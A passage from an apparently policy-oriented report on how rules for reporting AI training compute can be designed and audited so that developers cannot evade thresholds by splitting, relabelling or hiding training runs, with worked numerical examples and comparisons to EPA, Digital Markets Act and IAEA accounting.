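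A lineage rule can also cover people who do very little training. If a student downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it on a single chip, the new model's total includes those operations. Exempting anyone who adds less than a minimum amount would exclude the student, but a developer could then qualify by splitting its training into small additions. To prevent this, the rule would have to add up everything one corporate group had contributed to the model before applying the exemption.

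### A rolling period

Work can also be split across calendar years. A developer that performs 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations in the last quarter of 2027 and the same number in the first quarter of 2028 stays below 10²⁶ in both years. If the rule instead totals the previous twelve months at the end of every quarter, the total in March 2028 is 1.8 × 10²⁶.

A developer can still stay within a twelve-month threshold of 10²⁶ operations by training very slowly. If it performs 0.25 × 10²⁶ operations every quarter, its twelve-month total never exceeds 10²⁶. At that rate, it would need 18 months to train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and three years to train one with 3.0 × 10²⁶. Seferis and Fist assumed that no frontier developer would wait longer than about 18 months, so the delay would probably deter developers from hiding their largest models, but perhaps not those just above the threshold.

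Rolling totals also make it harder to see when work took place. If a developer performs 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations in one quarter and none afterwards, its rolling total stays at 2.0 × 10²⁶ for four quarters and then falls to zero, so a report would also need to give the latest quarter's figure. The rule doesn't specify whose work to add up, so it is useful only when combined with a group-wide or lineage rule.

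### All compute, once a developer is covered

The fourth rule uses a threshold only to decide which developers must report. A covered developer reports its total compute, including small runs, experiments and tests. Recording one run as four doesn't change the total, and reclassifying an evaluation as training doesn't either, because the total includes both.

The total should come with a breakdown, but listing every job would be impractical. A rule could require a separate entry for each job above 10²⁴ operations and one combined figure for the rest. Suppose a developer reports a total of 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations, with 2.7 × 10²⁶ in separate entries and 0.3 × 10²⁶ in the combined figure. If its engineers start logging their work in smaller pieces, those amounts might become 0.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.4 × 10²⁶. The official would lose detail but could see from the larger combined figure that this had happened,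 and could ask why.

This rule depends on the developer being covered in the first place and staying covered. EPA keeps facilities covered by making them continue to report after their emissions fall. Under the eCFR, a facility can stop only after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes or three below 15,000, unless it closes or merges into another reporting facility. It must also explain the reduction, and must resume reporting if its emissions return to 25,000 tonnes. BIS's seven quarterly confirmations would have had a similar effect for a shorter time, but BIS would have asked only whether anything exceeded the threshold. EPA collects the actual figures throughout, so it would see emissions gradually rising again.

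The rule does little about companies that have never crossed the threshold. A group that kept each subsidiary below the threshold from the start would have nothing to report, unless the coverage test added the subsidiaries together.

### A ban on fragmentation

The fifth rule is a general ban on dividing things up to avoid a threshold. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms as "gatekeepers", has one in Article 13. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a company must not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services, by any means, "in order to circumvent" the Act's numerical thresholds. If the Commission suspects a company of doing this, it can demand any information it considers necessary to find out.

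Such a clause is attractive mainly because it is broad. It needs no list of forbidden arrangements, so it could apply to a contract or joint venture that legislators had not thought of. But the words "in order to" limit it to deliberate avoidance, so of the three developers that each recorded four runs of 0.75 × 10²⁶, only the one that meant to avoid the threshold would have to correct its report.

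Even that developer might escape, because checking a model between stages is good engineering and the developer could give that as its reason for the split. An official would need internal messages or a witness to show that it had a different motive. The Digital Markets Act reduces this difficulty by adding that no such practice prevents the Commission from designating the company as a gatekeeper. But "such practice" still seems to mean a split made to avoid the thresholds, so the provision does not clearly cover a split made for innocent reasons.

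The Act's annex is more useful in ordinary cases. A company may not treat two services of the same kind as distinct "mainly on the basis" of different domain names or geography. A social network with a separate website in each EU country therefore has to count the users of all the sites, whatever its reason for separating them.

An AI law could similarly say that a developer may not treat two training runs as distinct mainly because they have different names, project codes, sites or start dates. All three developers would then have to add up their runs. An AI law should not copy the annex's rule that services are distinct if people use them for different purposes, because a developer could argue that pre-training and reinforcement learning have different purposes. A test based on whether both runs contributed to the same weights would be harder to dispute.

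### How the rules compare

The table shows whether each rule keeps the relevant compute in the report. The first and fourth rows assume that the rule covers only work inside the corporate group.

| Rule | Splitting | Merging | Moving | Renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all companies under common control | Works | Total survives, detail may not | Works within the group, fails outside it | Works for the total |
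| Add up a model's lineage | Works | Works if each run counts once | Works if the compute figure travels with the weights | Works if the record links old and new names |
| Add up a rolling twelve months | Works only for splits in time | No protection for detail | Catches short delays, but not transfers between companies | No protection |
| Report all compute once covered | Works | Total survives, detail may not | Works within the group, fails outside it | Works for the total |
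| Ban fragmentation intended to avoid a threshold | Covers deliberate splits only | Does not normally apply | Covers deliberate moves only | Covers a new name only if it disguises a split |

No rule works in every case, but the rules fail in different enough ways that each can cover some of the others' gaps. A sensible combination would apply the coverage test to the whole group over a rolling year, then require the group to report its total compute with no further threshold. The group would also report a separate lineage total for each large model, showing the compute that went into it. A broad clause could cover the remaining gaps. Ideally, it would apply regardless of intent, and intent would affect only the penalty.

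Merging needs its own safeguard, because none of these sums preserves detail. Under the IFRS Foundation's international accounting standard for company segments, a company may combine two segments only if they have similar economic characteristics and combining them fits the standard's basic purpose. An AI rule could similarly let a developer combine test results only where the model version, the tools and the type of risk were the same. The developer would then have to report the 8 failures in 200 trials of an internal model separately from the 1,800 trials of the version on sale.

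### Broad and narrow counting

A rule also has to define which operations go into the sum. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) proposed principles for standards that would make the count harder for developers to manipulate. Under their definition, one developer can include several legal entities, so setting up a new company for part of the work does not create a new developer. This is similar to New York's "acting in concert" wording.

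The lineage rule would also count upstream compute, meaning the compute used for earlier models that contributed to the new one. This is stricter than the EU guidelines on distillation.

Another of their principles is that developers should provide itemised accounts. A single figure of 9 × 10²⁵ could leave out a teacher model, a batch of synthetic data or a round of fine-tuning, and an official could not tell. If the account lists each of these, an item wrongly entered as zero is at least visible. An official who disagrees with a developer about whether to include an item can also recalculate the total without asking for a new report.

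A reporting rule is harder to evade if exceeding either a cost threshold or a compute threshold is enough to trigger it. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both, so a developer could escape by staying below either one. For example, a subsidiary might rent its parent's chips at a low internal price and train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $90 million on paper. That model would exceed the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million cost threshold. If exceeding either were enough, the model would be covered whatever the internal price.

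The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, recommends leaving discarded branches of a model out of the compute total. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, continues training it in three different ways with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each, and keeps the best version. The Forum would count 8 × 10²⁵ operations, below the American threshold, although the developer performed 1.2 × 10²⁶.

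The Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model contains no information from them. That is a fair argument if the figure is meant to indicate what the model can do, but the figure is a third too low as a measure of the developer's activity. The developer also decides when to discard a branch, and could later use a discarded one to generate training data or merge it into the main model. The rule would then need to add that branch's compute back to the total.

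Some of the Forum's other recommendations make a count harder to change. The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whether the numbers are 16-bit or 8-bit, so a developer can't lower the count by switching format. It also recommends including all the compute that went into separately trained models if the developer combines them and trains the result further. Models that work together without being combined, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, are still counted separately.

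The Forum's advice on variants is more troubling for periodic reports. If several versions of one foundation model exceed the threshold, the developer would report only the best version in each fixed period, such as six months. The Forum argues that assessing every version would be extremely expensive and add little. But "best" can mean the highest benchmark score or the developer's overall judgement. A slightly weaker version with fewer safeguards, used only by the company's own staff, could go unreported even if it was riskier. Developers could still report such versions voluntarily.

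The broad and narrow approaches serve partly different purposes. The Forum wants an indicator of one model's capabilities, so that developers apply safety measures to the right models. Periodic reporting is also supposed to show how much developers are doing and how that changes, and narrow counting is poorly suited to this. Casper, Bailey and Schreier noted that the Forum's guidelines were the only public ones they knew of, and that the guidelines represented industry interests. Legislators who adopted them for lack of an alternative would also adopt the narrow approach.

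### Keeping the reports comparable over time

A good aggregation rule gives the right total for one quarter, but an official also needs to compare that total with the previous quarter's. For this, each company, model, training run and cluster should have an identifier that stays the same when its name changes. If a project splits in two, the developer would give each part a new identifier and record the original project's identifier alongside it.

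EPA keeps reports traceable when one facility absorbs another. Under eCFR's *§ 98.4 Authorization and responsibilities of the designated representative*, an oil and gas company that buys a whole facility in a basin where it already reports must merge the two. It must also tell EPA that the acquired facility will stop reporting and give the merged facility's identification number, so someone reading the old facility's records can find where its emissions are now reported.

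An AI developer could keep a log of every change to its projects or entity definitions and send it with each report. Each entry would give the date, the old and new identifiers, the reason, and how much compute had moved, which would link a closed project to its renamed successor. Several years of entries would show whether the developer's changes tended to lower its reported total.

The log needs to cover purchases of other companies. Under Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper must tell the Commission about any planned merger with a digital business, even if the deal is too small for ordinary merger rules. If the merger takes more of the gatekeeper's services over the thresholds, the gatekeeper has two months to report this. The Commission must publish a list of the acquisitions every year. The American merger rules that Wollmann studied did not require companies to report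 small deals, so regulators stopped noticing them.

#### Restating earlier periods

A log explains a change, but to correct the trend the developer has to recalculate its earlier reports with the new units, which accountants call restatement. Suppose a developer used 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations last year, buys a company that used 1.0 × 10²⁶ in the same year, and together they use 3.3 × 10²⁶ this year. The published figures show growth of 65 per cent. If the developer restates last year's total as 3.0 × 10²⁶, the growth is 10 per cent.

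The GHG Protocol, a widely used standard for company emissions, requires a company to choose a base year, publish a policy for recalculating that year's emissions, and state how large a change must be before it recalculates them. Structural changes in the company are one of the triggers (Exponential Roadmap Initiative, *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard*, 2026).

A minimum size for restatement is reasonable, but a developer could avoid it by splitting a large change into smaller ones. If only changes affecting at least 5 per cent of its compute require restatement, a developer could make five changes of 4 per cent each, affecting a fifth of its compute in total, and never restate. The minimum should apply to the total of all changes since the last restatement.

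Changes in method need the same treatment. Like the Commission, the Frontier Model Forum lets developers estimate compute from either the model's design or the chips. Its chip method multiplies chip-days by top speed, so if the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed, the result is 2.5 times the design method's. A developer that switched methods could report 1.5 × 10²⁶ one year and 0.6 × 10²⁶ the next for identical work. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission, see a need for standard methods. They also propose reviewing the thresholds regularly, and each revised threshold would be another occasion to restate.

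Restatement takes substantial work. In working group minutes published by GHG Protocol (2026), one member said that large organisations often restructure every year, at any time of year, and that a buyer typically cannot get a full year's data in the year of an acquisition. AI developers might have less trouble because chips and scheduling software keep detailed logs, but only if somebody has preserved the logs and the buyer receives them.

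Paragraph 29 of the accounting standard, in the version from Australia's accounting standards board (AASB), allows for this difficulty. After an internal reorganisation, a company need not restate earlier periods if the information is unavailable and would cost too much to produce. It must then normally report the current year under both the old and new segments, which gives readers one year of overlap. An AI developer could do the same for one quarter whenever it changed its units.

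#### Duties that pass to successors

Under EPA's rules for sales, breaking up a facility does not end the duty to report. Suppose a producer whose facility emits 80,000 tonnes a year sells the wells to four companies that have no others in the basin. Each buyer now emits 20,000 tonnes, below the threshold, but must start reporting as a new facility. If its emissions stay level, it must continue for five years. The seller must tell EPA who bought the wells.

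The buyer also reports for the whole year in which it made the purchase, so no months go unreported. An equivalent AI rule would require anyone who acquired part of a covered developer's models, chips or staff to keep reporting for a fixed time, however small the part. It would cover a business that a developer spun off, but probably not a start-up that former employees founded with new money. Legislators may not want to cover such start-ups, since people are free to change jobs.

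### What broader rules cost

A broad rule can count a joint venture's work twice if both owners report all of it. Assigning half to each owner corrects the total, but if the venture performs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, each owner is assigned only 0.6 × 10²⁶, which is below the threshold, so neither reports. It is better to compare the venture's full total with the threshold and have one company file the report.

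EPA requires each facility to appoint one representative, whose reports legally bind all the owners and operators. The Digital Markets Act instead makes the company responsible for avoiding double counting and undercounting, and for explaining its method and any remaining risk. An AI rule could use both ideas by requiring a joint venture to name a single reporter. The owners would then list the venture's identifier in their own reports so that officials knew to subtract the venture's figures.

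Confidentiality is a more serious objection to lineage rules. To calculate a total, a company that builds on another's model needs to know how much compute went into it, and the original developer may not want to tell a competitor. The developer could instead give the figure to the authority and only an identifier to its customers, and the authority would calculate the total. This keeps the figure from competitors, but creates a government database of commercially sensitive information that would need strong protection against theft. The arrangement also doesn't help when the source of AI-generated training data is unknown, as with text collected from the public internet.

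The burden on companies should be manageable while so few train frontier models. EPA's greenhouse gas scheme covered more than 8,000 facilities in 2026, whereas BIS estimated that at most 15 AI companies would have to report. According to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, some businesses that EPA regulates asked it to keep at least part of the scheme, partly because the data help them comply with foreign laws. AI developers could also support reporting if several governments accepted one set of accounts, but they would have more reason to complain if each demanded its own.

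That comparison may not hold for long. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Counting upstream compute would put more models over the threshold, including many small models distilled from large ones. A regulator could raise the threshold to compensate, but would then miss some models trained from scratch.

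A better rule would vary what companies must report according to how much of the training they do. A company whose own chips supplied little of a model's training compute could name the model it started from and state how much compute it added, which might take an afternoon. Only groups that do a lot of training themselves would have to provide full accounts, test results and restatements. A university laboratory that fine-tuned a frontier model would then remain in the lineage record without having to report as much as the model's original developer.

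## How can an auditor find activity that no unit has reported?

Aggregation rules can't count a job that the developer never lists. An auditor can look for missing jobs through reconciliation, which compares the total declared work with an independent figure for the most work the developer's chips could have done. The difference is the unexplained remainder.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this method for checking treaties and calls it compute accounting. The operator of a data centre would show that its chips were busy with permitted work, leaving too little capacity for a forbidden training run. Under a periodic reporting rule, an auditor could use the same arithmetic to check that a list of jobs is complete.

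### From a list of chips to a remainder

The auditor starts by listing every chip the developer owns or rents, with its type, its location and the dates when the developer could use it. If the developer rented chips to another company for a month, the auditor leaves them off the list for that month.

The auditor can't rely on the developer's own inventory alone, because it may omit chips that are running unreported work. Invoices, leases and electricity bills offer some independent evidence. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips use about 300 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A bill for 390 gigawatt-hours could mean that the developer is running another 30,000 chips or that its cooling is inefficient.

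Site visits also help, but an inspector has to know what to look for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines already smuggled to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works. A developer hiding its training would instead want real machines to be missing from the list, so an inspector who only confirmed that every listed chip existed would not catch it.

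The next step is to calculate how much work the chips could have done:

available operations = chips × seconds × top speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips with a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about that of an Nvidia H100, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

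100,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The auditor then adds up all the declared jobs, including the tests and failed runs that other reports leave out. The easiest unit for this is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour. The developer has 216 million chip-hours. The figures below are invented and assume 40 per cent utilisation throughout.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours (millions) | Equivalent operations (10²⁵) |
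|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 100 | 14.2 |
| Smaller experiments | 40 | 5.7 |
| Failed and abandoned runs | 14 | 2.0 |
| Tests of finished models | 6 | 0.9 |
| Answering users' questions | 20 | 2.8 |
| Repairs and recorded idle time | 11 | 1.6 |
| Unexplained remainder | 25 | 3.6 |
| Total available | 216 | 30.8 |

The remainder is 12 per cent of the total, enough for a training run of more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It doesn't prove that such a run took place, because software may have failed to log restarts or a contractor may have used some of the machines.

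An auditor can learn more from the pattern of the missing hours than from their number. If every chip has just under three unexplained hours a day, the likely cause is poor record-keeping. If 20,000 chips in one building have no records for 52 days in a row, the total is the same 25 million chip-hours, but the auditor has a much better reason to suspect a training run.

Jobs that repeat calculations to save memory can make it look as if some activity went unreported, because the chips perform more operations than the developer has to declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The EU lets providers leave repeated calculations out of a model's total, so the developer could have properly declared the lower figure. For each job, an auditor therefore needs both the number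 of operations that count towards the model's total and the number the chips performed.

### How much could an error hide?

The EU's 30 per cent margin applies to a provider's estimate for one model, not to a whole facility. If an auditor applied it to this facility's 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance would be about 9 × 10²⁵. A developer could then hide a run nine times the EU's threshold and just below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

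To notice a missing run of 10²⁵ operations in this facility, the auditor would need a total accurate to about 3 per cent. Uncertainty about utilisation alone makes that difficult. If the chips ran at 45 per cent utilisation instead of the assumed 40, they could have performed another 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Published estimates have errors much larger than 3 per cent. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare an estimate based on hardware with one based on the model's design, but note that the two can differ by a factor of two. They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that a provider had broken the rules. That test could expose a wildly false report, but not one that moved a provider's total from just above a threshold to just below it.

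Counting chip-hours avoids much of the problem, because the auditor can tell whether a chip was in use without estimating its utilisation. Thirty per cent of this facility's chip-hours is equivalent to 30,000 chips running all quarter, which would be hard to dismiss as a rounding error. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest measuring chip-hours with electricity meters on each server's power supply, and using cameras and tamper-evident packaging to detect interference. They point out that the industry already bills by the chip-hour.

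A developer can hide work inside a declared job by overstating the chip-hours it used. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ operations at 30 per cent utilisation, which would take about 94 million chip-hours. If the run actually achieved 45 per cent, it needed only 62 million. The developer could use the other 31 million for a secret run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the declared job would still appear to account for all the chip-hours.

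To catch this, the auditor has to check the number of operations as well as the hours. Baker and colleagues propose calculating that number from the declared model, data and code, or rerunning part of the job while software or counters on the chip record what it does. If the rerun runs at 45 per cent, the developer has to explain why the original was so slow.

### The comparison with nuclear material

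Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their plutonium and uranium, using this calculation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The discrepancy is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement contains some error. Inspectors therefore test whether it is larger than measurement error could reasonably explain. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium between two stocktakes, and the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 10 kilograms. If inspectors investigate only when the discrepancy exceeds three standard deviations, up to 30 kilograms could go missing without an alarm. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough to make a bomb possible. Because measurement alone could miss a loss of that size, inspectors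 also use seals and cameras.

Large computing facilities have the same weakness. An error of 1 per cent is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for the developer with 100,000 chips, well below the EU's threshold, but 3 × 10²⁵ for a developer with a million of the same chips, which is three times the threshold. As developers grew, an auditor would have to measure more accurately to detect a run of the same size.

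An auditor can also look at several periods together, as in the nuclear method. If the remainder is 3 per cent in each of four quarters, the 100,000-chip developer has about 9 × 10²⁴ unexplained operations each quarter and 3.7 × 10²⁵ over the year. Random errors should sometimes make the declared jobs exceed the available total, so if the declared jobs always fall short, the auditor should suspect a faulty method or a hidden job.

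Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium again at the next stocktake, but an auditor who doubts last quarter's chip-hours can recount the chips without being able to measure what they did. Reconciliation therefore depends on meters and logs that were already running during that quarter, and on nobody having altered them since.

Unlike a missing kilogram of plutonium, which must have gone somewhere, missing operations may never have happened, because chips wait for data, break down or stand idle. Errors in utilisation estimates also may not cancel across sites as random weighing errors partly do. If ten sites each have an independent error of 5 per cent, the error on the total is about 1.6 per cent, but if all ten use the same mistaken utilisation figure, the total is still wrong by 5 per cent.

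An auditor can also infer less from missing compute than from missing plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium has a fairly direct connection to a weapon, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations could produce a dangerous model or a useless one. Unexplained compute is therefore little more than a reason to ask questions.

### What cloud providers can count

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with six commercial providers, large and small, about the data they collect. To bill a customer, a provider has to know which machines the customer reserved and for how long. Many also record power use and network traffic to keep the machines running properly, and some record how heavily each chip is used. They do not normally inspect the customer's code or data.

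A provider can estimate a customer's compute from these records in two ways. The theoretical method multiplies the top speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. The empirical method uses measurements, such as the chips' own counters, memory traffic or electricity use. Electricity use is a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to performance. Even a good measurement gives only an upper limit for any one training run, since the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs.

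The theoretical method also depends heavily on its inputs. Heim and colleagues say that 60,000 H100s would take 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 34 per cent utilisation. If each chip's top speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time at the same utilisation. A provider's report should therefore include the top speed and utilisation it assumed, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

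Avellar and Grunewald turn this into a regular audit. They designed it to enforce possible limits on how much computing power foreign cloud companies can sell to certain customers, but it would also suit a reporting rule. The provider calculates the compute for each job, adds up the jobs for each customer, and compares the result with all the chip-hours it billed. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor, with supporting billing and usage records.

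They also want cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. If a developer buys 6 × 10²⁵ operations from each of four providers, no provider sees a total above 10²⁶. With a shared customer identifier, the providers could add up the purchases and see that the developer had bought 2.4 × 10²⁶. This would work only if all four took part and recognised the developer's subsidiaries as one customer.

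Avellar and Grunewald think such audits could start within about a year and rate their effectiveness as medium. That rating is their judgement, since nobody has tried the audits. The accreditation system for auditors doesn't exist yet, and as of July 2026 American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips.

Comparing declared jobs with bills also misses unreported work that nobody bills for, because it appears in neither figure. A company that develops AI on its own cloud may not invoice itself. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not be able to escape oversight by calling its use internal. An auditor can account for unbilled work by comparing declared jobs with the chip-hours of all installed machines, billed or not.

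European regulators would have trouble forcing companies to hand over these records, because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof. An honest developer might well agree, but a developer hiding activity could submit records from three cloud companies and omit those from a fourth.

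### Detecting a job split among accounts

A provider's total for a customer can also include hundreds of unrelated jobs, so someone has to work out which ones belong together. Seferis and Fist think compute structuring can be detected, and they propose two algorithms for identifying related jobs.

Seferis and Fist's first algorithm sorts individual jobs by comparing them with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds all three thresholds or the customer declares it to be training. It classifies other jobs as "potentially training" if they exceed one or two thresholds, and clears them only if they are below all three. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total operations for this stage, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach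 it in about 29 days.

For each customer, the second algorithm takes the jobs that might be training and combines those that ran one after another, as well as those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If a combination exceeds the reporting threshold, or performs operations fast enough to reach it within a few years, the customer faces an inspection.

Seferis and Fist only reasoned through possible cases, so there is no measured detection rate. They considered whether a developer could hide a run by dividing it into stages, spreading it across accounts that work in parallel, or disguising it as something else, such as a weather simulation. Stages fail because the second algorithm adds them up. Parallel accounts fail because they have to exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, unless the parts can train almost independently. A disguise fails, they argue, because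 a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations the training needs.

These arguments are convincing, but the method could produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist want the speed threshold to be low enough that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. For a model of 10²⁶ operations and a limit of three years, that is about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 2,700 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Any customer that kept that many chips busy with possible training would face an inspection, although recent frontier runs have used tens of thousands. Seferis and Fist expect the burden to be acceptable because few companies can afford frontier training, but far more can afford 2,700 chips.

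### Totals that match although the labels are wrong

A false report can also reconcile perfectly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its data centre for inference (running finished models) and 20 per cent for training, when it is using the whole facility for one large training run. In the 100,000-chip example, the developer would declare about 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training, below the American threshold, and 2.5 × 10²⁶ of inference. These would add up exactly to the facility's total of 3.1 × 10²⁶, all of which was actually training.

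The auditor therefore has to check what the jobs were. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to have recognisable features, such as tens of thousands of chips working at a steady rate, regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the outside world. In one set of experiments they cite, software was 95 per cent accurate at identifying which of ten types of AI model a job involved. The researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves under fairly standard conditions, so the software might be less accurate on real ones. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

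An auditor can also compare the computing a developer attributes to inference with its business records. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations on a model with 500 billion parameters would process about 250 trillion tokens. If customers paid for only 10 trillion, the auditor can ask who used the rest. Legitimate use by the developer's own staff may explain the gap. But reinforcement learning also involves running a model to produce a great many answers, so a developer could describe much of that training as internal inference.

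An auditor can also pick some of the work at random and ask the developer to run it again. Sampling by chip-hour is more likely to find a large hidden run than sampling entries in the job log. If the run is one of a thousand entries in the log, a random sample of 30 entries will probably miss it. If the auditor picks 30 random chip-hours and asks what each chip was doing, a run that used 10 per cent of the chip-hours will appear in the sample about 96 per cent of the time. Splitting that run into a hundred jobs doesn't change those odds, because it still uses the same number of chip-hours.

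In future, auditors might be able to use records produced by the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each chip to produce a "receipt" of which data went in and how the chip processed them. With enough receipts, an auditor could trace a finished model back through every job that contributed to it, whatever the developer called those jobs. One unsolved problem is that if a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote elsewhere, the receipts would show the text but not the compute used to produce it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring an audited explanation for any outside data.

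### What the state audits could check

The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to the developer's compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, although Skadden describes it as covering compliance with the act's obligations. Section 10 contains the duties on safety frameworks and transparency reports, the three-month summaries of internal-use risks and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report safety incidents is in section 15, so it appears to be outside the audit.

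The auditor can therefore check the three-month summaries against the assessments behind them. If a developer combined 8 failures in 200 trials with 1,800 clean trials of another version, an auditor who read the original results could see this and report the combined figure as misleading. The state agency would have had no reason to question that figure.

The auditor may also be able to ask for chip records, but this is less certain. Nothing in section 10 requires a developer to account for its chips, but the law grants the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The safety framework has to apply to all the developer's frontier models, and a model is a frontier model because of the compute used to train it. An auditor could therefore reasonably argue that it needs the records of large training jobs to check that the framework covers every such model. The developer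 could reply that a list of models is enough.

Even if the auditor wins that argument and finds 25 million unexplained chip-hours, the unexplained hours would not themselves break the law. The auditor would have to connect them to something the law requires, such as reporting an assessment that the developer made but left out of its summaries. The auditor could still criticise the developer's record-keeping, because the report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls.

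To protect trade secrets or security, the developer can also make the auditor review documents on its premises and limit note-taking and copying. An auditor could reasonably read a safety policy under those limits, but reconciling millions of log entries without copying them would be slow. The developer could help by providing a secure computer on site.

State officials will see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and keeps the full version. The report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so officials should learn whether the auditor looked at the chip records, unless the developer redacts that part.

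California has no audit of this kind. Ziosi and her co-authors, one of whom now works at the state office that receives the summaries, recommend that the state strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Better evaluators would help California judge whether a developer had tested a model properly, but they might not notice that a model had not been reported. Noticing that takes someone who can read scheduling logs and electricity bills.

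### Employees who know about a missing run

An engineer who worked on an unreported run could tell the auditor about it directly. Erben and colleagues recommend protecting employees of both AI developers and cloud companies who report violations, and note that the EU AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive. A whistleblower can also explain what a job was for, which an auditor may struggle to work out from logs.

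According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the employee who made the report every month and give directors and officers a summary every quarter. California's protections are weaker, and New York's law has none.

However, the Illinois definition of a "covered employee" may be too narrow to help auditors find unreported runs. The term means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The people who schedule jobs, maintain the chips or pay the electricity bill are the most likely to notice an unreported run, and they may not qualify. Staff at an outside cloud company probably don't qualify either.

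Whistleblowers are also an unreliable source of routine information. They can report an omission only if they know that a run should have been in the report, and this is harder when reports are confidential. An engineer who never sees the three-month summary can't tell that it leaves out the model she tested. A developer could fix this with little effort by letting the staff who carried out each assessment read its summary before the developer sends it to the state.

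### Keeping the records confidential

Developers have good reasons not to hand over a full job log, which could show a competitor when the next model will be ready, how large it is and which experiments failed. Sharing among cloud companies is particularly sensitive, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and also build their own models. If they exchanged customer totals directly, each would learn how much its rivals were training.

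Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report large jobs to a central body under customer identifiers instead of names. That reduces the risk, but so few companies train at this scale that a rival could probably guess who "customer 7" was. It would be safer for each provider to send its totals only to the regulator, which would add them up and share nothing with the providers.

An auditor could protect the developer's own records in a similar way, by reading the full log on the developer's premises and giving the authority only the total chip-hours, the total for each kind of work and the unexplained remainder. The authority would ask for individual entries only if the remainder were too large or kept recurring. The developer would have to preserve the log in the meantime, since nobody can reconstruct afterwards how the chips were used.
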